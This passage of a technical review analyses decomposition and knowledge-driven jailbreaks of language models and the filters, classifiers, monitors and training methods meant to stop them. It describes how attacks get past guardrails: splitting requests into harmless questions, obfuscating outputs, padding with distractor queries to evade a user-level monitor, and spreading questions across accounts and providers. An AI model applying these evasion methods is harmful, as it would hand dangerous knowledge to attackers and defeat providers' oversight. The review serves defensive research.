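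The table shows full successes on the HarmBench goals. Multi-Agent Jailbreak is an older decomposition attack that plans all its questions in advance. The last row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, where the attacking model answered the harmful requests without using a target model.

| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
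| Plain request | 15.1% | 22.2% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 81.0% | 90.5% | 27.8% | 3.2% |
| TAP | 82.4% | 84.9% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| X-Teaming | 59.5% | 76.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Multi-Agent Jailbreak | 79.4% | 81.8% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| CKA-Agent | 96.8% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| Attacking model alone | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

Attacks that rewrite a harmful prompt, such as PAIR and TAP, did well on the Gemini models but very badly on Claude Haiku 4.5. Wei and colleagues describe their success rates on Haiku as near 0%, which is accurate for most of them, but TAP reached 10.4% on HarmBench and 12.4% on StrongREJECT. CKA-Agent succeeded on 96.9% of the StrongREJECT goals. It also remained effective against input filters, and largely so even when the target could see the whole conversation.

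The two decomposition attacks succeeded almost equally often on every target, however cautious the target was. Harmless-looking questions may get past all four models equally well. But the attacker's model writes the final answer, so the target can't refuse at that step, and the attacker's model can fill any gaps from its own memory. If the attacks relied mostly on that memory, their success would also vary little between targets.

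### How much the target contributed

The last row of the table gives considerable support to this second explanation. Without any target, the attacking model fully succeeded on 98 of the 126 goals (78%). Multi-Agent Jailbreak used the same attacking model and scored within about four percentage points of that on every target, so there is little sign that it learned anything from the targets.

CKA-Agent did better than its attacking model alone. On each target, it succeeded on 26 or 27 of the 28 goals that the attacking model had failed without help. Wei and colleagues conclude that the target is an indispensable source of knowledge, which may be true for these goals. But these goals account for only 26 of the 121 successes on Claude Haiku 4.5. The headline rate of 96% measures how often the attacker ended up with a harmful answer, and in most of those cases it could have written one without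 the target.

Even the 26 may overstate the target's contribution, because the attacking model answered without the search that CKA-Agent uses. CKA-Agent can follow several lines of questioning, and it stops when a judge accepts the combined answer. A fairer control would run the same search with the attacking model answering its own questions.

Part of the trouble lies with HarmBench. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, used a simple jailbreak on weak models and found that most scored over 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime goals. A test that weak models can pass leaves a strong model little to add. They define *misuse uplift* as the difference that the strong model makes:

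uplift = success with the strong model's help − success of the weak model alone

To measure it, they generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that weak models usually got wrong, that a safety-trained model refused to answer, and that three strong, compliant models answered the same way. This left only 50 multiple-choice biology questions.

GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked these questions directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. Decomposition with Qwen2.5-7B as the attacking model reached 45.3%, and 50.6% after the researchers trained the attacking model to ask better questions. The rise from 1.3% makes the effect look bigger than it is, because refusals count as wrong answers and guessing would score higher. Qwen2.5-7B alone scored near chance. If each question has four options, chance is 25%, and the uplift by the researchers'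 definition was roughly 20 to 25 percentage points. That is still substantial, and the attacking model's prior knowledge can't easily explain it.

Decomposition was most useful against cautious models. Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered 64.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and several conventional jailbreaks worked better on it than decomposition did. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, which suggests that they did not always appear harmless. The test used 50 questions and took the answers that three models agreed on as correct, so some of those answers may be wrong.

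In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the study by Zhang and colleagues. They note that the model that split up the tasks may have been as capable as the target, so the study can't isolate what the target contributed. Their own experiments add the control that CKA-Agent lacks by comparing an attacking model alone, the same model with software that helps it plan and keep notes, and the same model and software with a strong model to consult.

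For requests about biological weapons, they used Gemma-4-31B with its refusals removed. An expert wrote a 100-point scale for each of eight kinds of request, and a judge model used these scales to score the answers. Gemma averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the software, and 83.1 with the software and either GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3. Of the 20.8-point gain, the software accounted for 13.0 points and the consulted model for 7.8. Comparing only the first and last scores would have attributed the whole gain to the consulted model.

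The software's share may be too high, because its instructions included material from the scoring scale, which revealed some of the judge's criteria to Gemma. Grok-4.3 was also both the judge and one of the two consulted models. The researchers caution that higher scores need not mean more real-world capability.

Consultation helped most with requests that drew on science with many legitimate uses. It helped little or not at all when even a small part of the request tended to reveal its purpose. This fits the theory of leakage, in which dual-use knowledge is the hardest to withhold.

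The computer-security tests didn't need a judge model, because software could check whether a solution worked. The tests used only tasks that the strong model could solve but refused under an added safety policy, and that the attacking model and its software had failed in three attempts. On one set of competition puzzles, Gemma-4-31B then solved 8 of 14 such tasks with help from GPT-5.5 and 7 of 9 with help from Claude Opus 4.8.

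Some of these successes could come from a selection effect. Russinovich and colleagues ran the unaided system first and gave only the assisted system a second round, so a task the unaided system had failed by bad luck could count as a gain from consultation. The added policy was also stricter than the companies' own safeguards. With only those safeguards in place, the strong models had solved every selected task when asked directly.

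The results depended heavily on the attacking model. The smaller Gemma-4-12B solved only 2 of 21 puzzles with GPT-5.5's help. On a harder set based on flaws in real software, Gemma-4-31B solved 3 of 9 tasks with GPT-5.5, while Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model of similar size, solved none of 22. On one task that both attempted with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemma-4-31B succeeded after sending three questions, while Muse-Glimmer-30B failed all three of its attempts. It sent 66 questions across those attempts, many about files that only it could open or facts it already had.

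## Filters and monitors around the model

A guardrail can stop a harmful answer that the model would have given, but only if the text it checks contains some sign of harm. Where that sign appears depends on the kind of knowledge the attack uses, and in a decomposition attack it may not appear in any single message.

### What each guardrail reads

The quiz assistant that must never name Australia's capital shows how guardrails differ. An *input filter* reads the player's message before the model answers. It would stop a direct question about the capital but could easily miss one about where the Australian parliament sits. An *output filter* reads the answer, so it would find "Canberra" however the player had asked. It would fail if the player had told the assistant to replace city names with fruit names, because "mango" means nothing without that instruction. An *exchange classifier* reads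 the input and answer together, so it could detect that "mango" stands for Canberra.

Suppose the player asks for the latitude of the parliament building and, a few questions later, for its longitude. Neither number is forbidden. A *conversation monitor* evaluates all the messages so far and what they might lead to, so it could detect that the two numbers give a location. If the player opens a new conversation before asking for the longitude, the provider needs a *user-level monitor*, which records what each account has asked across conversations.

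An exchange classifier may also receive the earlier conversation, but it judges whether the current answer is harmful in that context, while a conversation monitor judges whether a series of individually harmless answers serves a harmful aim.

The last two columns of this table are inferences from what each guardrail reads, not test results.

| Guardrail | What it reads | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
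|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | One message, with any pasted document | Domain context about a known hazard; openly harmful specialist requests | Indirect specialist wording; historical and connected facts |
| Output filter | One answer | A harmful final answer, whatever knowledge led to it | Answers in code; answers that are harmless alone |
| Exchange classifier | An answer with its input | Coded answers; a request scattered through one long input | Harm spread over several harmless exchanges |
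| Conversation monitor | Every message so far | A gradual move from history to the present; connected facts in one conversation | Questions asked in separate conversations |
| User-level monitor | An account's record | Connected facts from several conversations | Questions spread over accounts or providers |

Checking the output looks especially useful against attacks that use domain context or historical openings. In both cases the target model eventually writes the harmful answer, so an output filter can check that answer without analysing the earlier conversation. This also avoids blocking the AI safety papers that researchers legitimately use.

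CKA-Agent takes this opportunity away, because the attacker's own model writes the final answer and the provider's guardrails never read it.

### Defences that check one request at a time

Wei and colleagues tested CKA-Agent and several older attacks against four defences, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target and HarmBench for the goals:

- The guardrail model Llama Guard 3.
- Rephrasing each prompt before the target receives it.
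- Changing some of its characters.
- Circuit Breaker, a model trained to disrupt its own internal processing when that processing is leading to harmful output. The researchers could not alter Gemini's internals, so they used Circuit Breaker as a separate guardrail.

The researchers present the results as a bar chart and describe them in general terms. Llama Guard 3 and Circuit Breaker considerably reduced the success of attacks that rewrite a harmful prompt, such as PAIR and TAP. Rephrasing and character changes gave modest protection. All the prompt-level defences did poorly against the two decomposition attacks, because they checked each question in isolation and each one looked harmless. Circuit Breaker reduced CKA-Agent's success the most, but the attack remained largely effective. Some attacks became slightly more successful under a defence. They suggest that rephrasing may help a prompt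 avoid detection and that refusals may lead the attacking model to a better strategy.

The test may understate how well these defences work. A guardrail around Gemini can at most keep Gemini's answers from the attacker. The attacking model reached about 78% without a target, so even a perfect guardrail could only lower the success rate from 96.8% to about 78%. A fall to 80% would mean that the defence had removed nearly everything the target contributed.

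A defence could show a larger effect against a weaker attacker. In another experiment, without these defences, Wei and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write the final answers while the original attacking model still asked the questions. Llama fully succeeded on 38.1% of the goals using only its own knowledge and on 77.8% when it could also use the conversation with the target. In this arrangement, a defence could lower the success rate by up to about 40 percentage points, compared with about 19 in the original.

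*KG-DF* (2025) aims to add relevant knowledge to single-request checks. Its software extracts the main ideas from a request and looks for similar entries in a security knowledge graph that the researchers prepared beforehand. The design needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers also add general knowledge to the graph to improve answers to ordinary requests.

This could help with indirect specialist wording. A graph that links "Australian parliament", "Canberra" and "capital" would let the quiz assistant's input filter recognise the question about parliament as a question about the capital. But the filter would flag a student who only wanted to know where parliament sits. A match shows that a request is close to a dangerous subject but gives little evidence of why someone is asking, which is the main difficulty with dual-use knowledge. The graph would also do little against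 decomposition unless the software compared several questions with it at once, because each question on its own might match only harmless entries.

Two newer defences have good results against other kinds of jailbreak. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a prompt in a fixed structure, rebuilds the prompt from the summary, and looks for missing content. It also checks the prompt's meaning directly. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts and answers with a growing library of known jailbreaks. Their main tests use code-like disguises, encodings, personas and optimised wording, so their detection rates can't be applied to plain factual questions. A plain question has little hidden structure to lose when DoubtProbe rebuilds it, and it may resemble nothing in GuardrailAgent's library.

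### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-tested guardrails here come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. It trains classifiers on artificial examples generated from a *constitution*, a written statement of which content to allow and which to block. The tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system that uses one classifier to check the input and another to check the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's models. The extra computation and the refusals made it hard to deploy.

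Cunningham and colleagues then found two ways around it. *Reconstruction attacks* scatter the parts of a harmful request through a longer harmless text and have the model put them back together. *Output obfuscation* makes the answer hard to interpret without the input, as the fruit names did in the quiz. Both usually made the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one attack that combined the two methods and 49% under another. These drops are jailbreak taxes of about 56% and 34% of its normal accuracy. Because the loss varied, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

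The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches as the model generates it, each time alongside the preceding conversation. A request whose parts were scattered often becomes recognisable in the answer, because the model has begun to put them back together.

Human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to make each version answer eight questions about these weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many rubric points as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a *high-risk vulnerability*. *Constitutional Classifiers* had a judge model grade answers on topics covered, technical depth and concrete steps, so the scores are better evidence that an answer was detailed than that it was correct.

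The older system had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. The rate per query fell by about half, but the drop could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four such vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The time needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

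The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older system. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier reads all the traffic and passes on about 10% of it. Only the exchange classifier can cause a refusal, so the first can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users. Together with newer models and other engineering changes, this arrangement cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone, though the questions and bounties differed. None of them found an attack that got the model to answer every question in nearly full detail, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

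The final system uses a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that reads the activations the model has already computed while writing. In its basic form, the probe calculates at each token *t*

probability of harm = σ(W · activations at *t* + b)

where training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the score (the part inside the brackets) over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't condemn a whole answer. They also direct the training towards the tokens that matter most, which lets the probe rate the opening of an answer as harmless even if the answer later becomes harmful.

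In the system Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe checks all traffic, and a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. They report that it uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier. If that classifier had the same 23% overhead as the older system, the new overhead would be under 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This is a strong result, but a real attacker may need only one answer.

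The new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial where it ran without blocking anything. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false alarm rate could be lower. But most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, so the overall rate could be low even if the system often flags those who do. If one exchange in a thousand concerned sensitive biology or chemistry and all the flags fell there, the system would be flagging half of those exchanges.

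The main advance against knowledge-driven jailbreaks is that the classifier can recognise a request that an attacker has split into parts within a single context. Attacks that use connected facts are a different problem, because each question is complete and has an acceptable answer. The vulnerability counts don't show how many red-teamers tried that approach or used expert material, so they are only indirect evidence about either method.

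### Monitors that follow the conversation

The simplest way to look for an aim spread across several questions is to include the earlier conversation in the target model's input. In CKA-Agent's main test, the target received each question separately. Wei and colleagues also ran a version that included the earlier questions and answers from the same line of enquiry. The table shows full successes.

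| Target model | HarmBench, separate questions | HarmBench, with history | StrongREJECT, separate questions | StrongREJECT, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 92.1% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 97.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 96.9% | 95.6% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that models trained to recognise single harmful prompts have not learned to combine intent over a long conversation, and the Gemini results fit that well. Wei and colleagues call GPT-oss-120B only marginally more resistant, but the attack's success rate against it on HarmBench fell by 19 percentage points, to almost exactly the 77.8% that the attacking model achieved alone. GPT-oss-120B may therefore have given the attacker very little help when it could see the conversation history. Partial successes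 rose from 1.6% to 16.7%, which is consistent with less useful replies, although the table doesn't show how many individual questions the model refused.

These models were also answering questions, and nobody had asked them to look for a hidden aim. A *sequential monitor* is a separate model whose only task is to look for one. After each message, it reads the conversation so far and rates how suspicious it is.

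Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed a monitor of this kind in 2025, along with DecomposedHarm, a set of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) turned DecomposedHarm's tasks for AI agents into a larger test. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending an email. The test has 582 harmful conversations and 583 harmless ones, and each harmful goal is split into 3 to 13 requests. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools.

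Pramod and colleagues measured when a monitor raised the alarm as well as whether it did. They define a *harm window* that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. If σₜ is the monitor's suspicion score after message *t* and θ is the threshold for an alarm, the first alarm comes at

t* = the earliest *t* for which σₜ ≥ θ

An alarm is well timed if t* falls inside the window. In one example, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and one at message 71 would be too late.

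The table gives results with Gemma as the monitor and thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. The researchers chose the best threshold separately for each of the last two columns. The AUC is the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First alarm inside the harm window |
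|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The combined intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant quotations extracted from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly improved detection. Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. The monitor that judged combined intent usually raised the alarm at the user's message just before the agent committed to something harmful, which may be what a provider wants when the harm lies in the next answer. Other early alarms were harder to defend, and one of the 21 that the researchers inspected came before any harmful content had appeared.

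When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong, though a provider might still want to know about the user.

A false alarm rate of 10% is far too high for a system that blocks people automatically. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful. A monitor that catches 95.6% of them would find about 96, but at a 10% false alarm rate it would also flag 9,990 harmless conversations. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be correct. Such a monitor could still select conversations for a more accurate one to check, as the low-compute first stage does in Anthropic's system.

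Another difficulty is the amount of computation required. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 messages over a conversation of length *n*, or 210 for 20 messages, unless the software can reuse its earlier work. The version that extracts quotations also needs two calls to the monitor for each of the agent's replies. Long conversations may also be harder to judge, since *LongGuard* found that guardrail models attend less to an unsafe passage as the harmless text around it grows.

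The detection figures probably overstate how well monitors would catch knowledge-driven jailbreaks. An agent that carries out a harmful task eventually does something visibly harmful, which may be why a monitor reading only the current message still caught 78.4% of cases. An attacker who collects facts, however, can stop asking before anything harmful appears. The main test also used fixed conversations, and Pramod and colleagues warn that success on them does not show how the monitor would perform against an attacker who is trying to evade it.

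### Monitors that follow the user

A monitor that checks each conversation separately cannot connect an attacker's questions if each one is asked in a new conversation. Brown and colleagues cite a report of people who used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. Asking for help with a cover letter or an interview answer is ordinary, and the fraud became apparent only when the provider compared many conversations.

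The researchers tested detection on decomposed versions of two sets of questions. The harmful set came from the difficult biosecurity and cybersecurity questions they had built to measure misuse uplift. The harmless set came from WMDP, an older set of questions on similar subjects that leading models almost always answer. The comparison is demanding because both sets concern sensitive subjects. The labels also depend on the source question, so a harmless fact counts as harmful if it was part of a harmful question.

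On single prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 for ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 for decomposed questions, only slightly better than guessing. Training it on a fifth of the prompts, all from the same attacking model that generated the test, raised the AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only 0.76 for decomposed questions.

Looking at the user's last few dozen prompts worked well when about half of them were harmful. An attacker who knew about this defence could beat it by asking many harmless questions, which pushed the harmful ones out of the monitor's limited memory. Brown and colleagues therefore designed a *stateful buffer*, which works as follows:

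1. The trained Llama Guard scores every new prompt for harm.
2. For each user, the system keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring prompts, however old they are.
3. A classifier reads them together, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If so, the system refuses the user's further requests.

The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier prompts. With the trained Llama Guard as the final classifier, the AUC rose from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users. The gain was greater with Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86, perhaps because this larger model is better at finding a pattern among many prompts. Storage costs little, and each new prompt needs one extra call to a classifier.

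Harmless distractor questions no longer defeated the monitor completely, but they still raised the false alarm rate considerably for every classifier. The buffer also depends on Llama Guard's scoring in the first step. If a decomposed question gets a low score, it may never reach the classifier that could have recognised it as part of the pattern.

### Several accounts and several providers

Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace every prompt to one user, though they acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts. An attacker who spread twelve biology questions over four accounts would leave only three in each record, which would look much like homework. A provider could try to link accounts through payment details, devices or similar behaviour, or require proof of identity for access to its strongest models. Each of these measures would collect more information about honest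 users. Brown and colleagues' detection figures don't show how well any of them would work.

Attacks spread across several providers are harder to detect because no company holds the whole record. In attacks like those that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested, the provider of the capable model sees only the harmless part of the task. If the weaker model runs on the attacker's own computer, no provider can monitor the rest. Companies could share warnings about suspicious accounts, but a harmless question sent once to each company gives them almost no evidence of harm to share. Glukhov and colleagues' upper bound on leakage rises with every question, and a provider can't count the questions sent to other companies.

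### Measured results

The rows below use different attacks and measures of success, so they do not form a ranking. A dash means the comparison did not include that figure.

| Defence | Attack tested | Success before and after, or detection | Over-refusal or false alarms | Was the attack adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, rephrasing, character changes or Circuit Breaker (Wei and colleagues) | CKA-Agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% before; still high after, with Circuit Breaker the most effective | – | Partly: it reacted to replies, but nobody designed it for these defences |
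| Conversation history given to the target (Wei and colleagues) | CKA-Agent on four models | 95.1–98.8% before; 78.6–96.9% after | – | Partly, as above |
| Input and output classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) | Human red-teaming | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries | Set to refuse 0.1% of a public chat dataset; 0.38% of production traffic for the 2025 system | Yes |
| Exchange classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | Human red-teaming | 2 in 226,000 queries | Set to refuse 0.1% of the same dataset | Yes |
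| Probe and classifier in two stages (Cunningham and colleagues) | Human red-teaming, over 1,700 hours | No attack drew out all eight answers in full detail | 0.05% of production traffic flagged | Yes |
| Sequential monitor of combined intent (Pramod and colleagues) | Decomposed agent tasks | 95.6% flagged, 16.6% inside the harm window | Up to 10% of harmless conversations | No |
| Llama Guard 3 on single prompts (Brown and colleagues) | Decomposed questions | AUC 0.60, or 0.76 after training | – | No |
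| Stateful buffer with Llama 3 70B (Brown and colleagues) | Decomposed questions from one account | AUC 0.86, against 0.71 on single prompts | Rises considerably when the attacker adds harmless questions | Yes, through added harmless questions |

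## Defences that change the model

A guardrail doesn't change the model, so the model may well answer a request that gets past the guardrail. Developers can also change the model itself, either by training it to handle dangerous knowledge more carefully or by trying to leave it without that knowledge.

### Discussing a paper without the harmful detail

Hung and colleagues tested two defences against JARGON, their attack that begins with a discussion of a safety paper. Both defences are meant to make the model join the academic discussion but withhold anything a person could act on.

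In the first defence, a separate model, gpt-oss-safeguard, reads the conversation alongside a written policy, classifies the request, and writes advice on how to answer it. The target model then receives this advice with the conversation.

The second defence is *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. To produce the examples, the researchers ran JARGON against Qwen3-8B with the first defence switched on, using three papers about jailbreaks and 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench. They left the conversations in which Qwen3-8B stayed safe unchanged. In the others, a language model found the harmful passages and reworded them. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B on the roughly 900 resulting conversations.

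| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| JARGON's success with no defence | 100% | 83% |
| JARGON's success with the outside safeguard | 61% | Model refused everything |
| JARGON's success after fine-tuning | 66% | 74% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), before and after fine-tuning | 73.0%, 72.5% | 64.7%, 62.7% |
| School maths (GSM8K), before and after fine-tuning | 88.2%, 88.5% | 75.5%, 72.1% |

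Both defences helped Qwen3-8B, but the attack still succeeded on nearly two thirds of the goals. The safeguard was useless on Llama 3 8B because its warnings made the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate on Llama by only nine percentage points and made the model slightly worse at general knowledge and maths. The training conversations came from Qwen3-8B, which may be one reason that model gained more.

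Even these modest gains may overstate the defence's effect. The training conversations seem to have used every goal in JailbreakBench. Hung and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models with two papers that were not in the training data, but they drew 50 goals for each paper from the same JailbreakBench set, so the models had almost certainly seen those goals in training. It is unclear whether the 66% and 74% come from these tests or from the main version of the attack, which uses one of the three training papers. In either case the overlap should favour the defence, so its effect on unfamiliar goals is probably smaller.

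The training data had another weakness. The instructions for rewording harmful passages were to use less direct language, keep as much of the original meaning as possible, and redact only where necessary. Some of the "safe" examples may therefore still contain the harmful information in milder words. A model trained on those examples would learn to change its tone more than its content.

Grading is also difficult when a model is supposed to discuss a subject but hold something back. Of 20 answers from GPT-5, three judge models counted 85% to 95% as successful attacks, while people counted 65%. Extracting the relevant claims before grading lowered one judge's figure from 90% to 70%. Hung and colleagues used this step in their main results, so the remaining error may be small, but they tested this step on very few answers.

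The general-knowledge and maths tests give little evidence for the claim that fine-tuning avoids over-refusal, because even a cautious model would refuse few of those questions. A better test would check whether the fine-tuned models still help a safety researcher understand a jailbreak paper.

### Refusals learned from specialist prompts

Zheng and colleagues tried a simpler kind of training with the prompts they had built from Wikidata. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, then fine-tuned separate copies to refuse 200 harmful prompts each. The copies differed only in the source of those prompts. The next table gives the success rate of harmful prompts against each copy. Its second column averages three public test sets (HarmfulQA, CatQA and HEx-PHI), and a dash marks a copy's own training set.

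| Source of the refusal examples | Public test sets | Wikidata, indirect | Wikidata, indirect and kept because they had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 79.0% | 90.0% |
| AdvBench | 11.3% | 36.0% | 55.5% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 20.7% | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Wikidata, openly harmful | 11.2% | 14.5% | 25.0% |
| Wikidata, indirect | 15.3% | – | 12.0% |
| Wikidata, indirect and kept because they had worked | 15.3% | 6.0% | – |

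Training on AdvBench and training on the openly harmful Wikidata prompts worked equally well on the public test sets. On indirect specialist prompts, the Wikidata examples worked much better, even though they were just as openly worded as AdvBench. This suggests that training on a subject helps a model to recognise indirect requests about it, which agrees with what Han and colleagues found for medical refusals.

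However, the indirect prompts are rewrites of openly harmful ones. If some test prompts were rewrites of training prompts, or closely resembled them, the copies trained on Wikidata had an unfair advantage. Testing on medicine after training on law, finance and education would help show whether they did.

The model's score on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell considerably, from 49.8% to between 42.7% and 43.6%, whichever prompts the researchers used. Zheng and colleagues are right that general ability was preserved at a level similar to the public datasets, but all five copies of the model lost six or seven percentage points.

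They also report no test of over-refusal, and a model that refused every request would have scored a perfect 0% in the table. This omission matters most for the indirect prompts, because a model that learns to refuse the question about the right to food might also refuse it when a political scientist asks.

### Rewarding a limited answer

Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's two-stage *safe-completions* method, which tries to avoid teaching the model to choose only between full help and refusal.

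In the first stage, a model writes example answers with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. The policy allows three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer that leaves out restricted detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. The researchers discard unsafe examples, remove the policy from the prompts, and train the new model on the remaining examples so that it learns to apply the policy even when the prompt doesn't include it.

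The second stage uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers and training makes highly scored answers more likely. One grader scores the answer's safety *s* and another its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative or a clear explanation of why the model has to hold back. Suppose someone asks the quiz assistant to name Australia's capital, which it must not do. The following scores are invented for illustration:

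- Naming Canberra is very helpful but breaks the rule, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.
- A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
- Explaining the rule and offering a history of the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne scores perhaps 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.
- A strong hint that partly gives the answer away might score 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Multiplying the scores makes the limited answer the best choice, whereas refusal training would have rewarded the bare refusal. It also penalises a slight breach less than a serious one.

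OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The policy on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user wanted advice or instructions, and now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft but no targeted or detailed guidance. If the user states an intention to do harm, it should refuse even the overview.

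Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, grading four answers to each prompt. The models in the first pair had the same design and training except for the safety method. The second pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completions but also differed from o3 in many other ways, so the first comparison is fairer.

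In the controlled pair, safe-completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer, though the paper gives the size of the improvement only in a chart. GPT-5 Thinking answered dual-use prompts safely about nine percentage points more often than o3. Yuan and colleagues measured helpfulness only among safe answers, and it rose slightly for dual-use prompts in the controlled pair. For malicious prompts, it rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model now offered an alternative instead of just refusing. However, the controlled model became slightly less safe on openly malicious prompts about wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues suggest that these extra failures were probably less serious.

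Another test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some that only looked dangerous. In the controlled pair, safety stayed the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers reached broadly similar conclusions. Three to five reviewers compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the answers from the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time. This is good evidence that limited answers can be more useful than refusals without being less safe, at least for the requests people ordinarily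 send.

However, those requests did not test jailbreaks. Hung and colleagues note that GPT-5.2, the most resistant of their seven models, uses safe-completions, but their full attack still succeeded against it on 93% of goals.

Knowledge-driven jailbreaks remain a problem partly because the method relies on general answers being safe, whereas Uppaal and colleagues' grader marked more than half of high-level answers on risky topics as unsafe. Another reason is that the method's graders score the answer to a single prompt, so training does not penalise a model for giving acceptable answers that add up to a forbidden one.

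*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative version of this approach, which keeps the model's decision to refuse but makes the refusal more explanatory and constructive.

### Unlearning and its reversal

All these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights, whereas unlearning is meant to remove it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) explains that researchers first proposed unlearning for privacy and copyright, to cancel the influence of particular training data. The report's standard for removing hazardous abilities is that the model should not recover them when someone tries to extract the knowledge, asks in another language, or fine-tunes the model a little. It adds that existing methods often fail this standard and may damage knowledge people want the model to keep.

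Circuit breaking, the technique behind the Circuit Breaker guardrail that Wei and colleagues tested, shows how such methods work. Researchers start with a collection of text on the unwanted subject and another of ordinary text. They add small sets of trainable weights at several layers of the model. They train these weights to keep the model's activations unchanged on ordinary text and, on the unwanted subject, to point the activations in a direction unrelated to the original one so that later layers can no longer use them.

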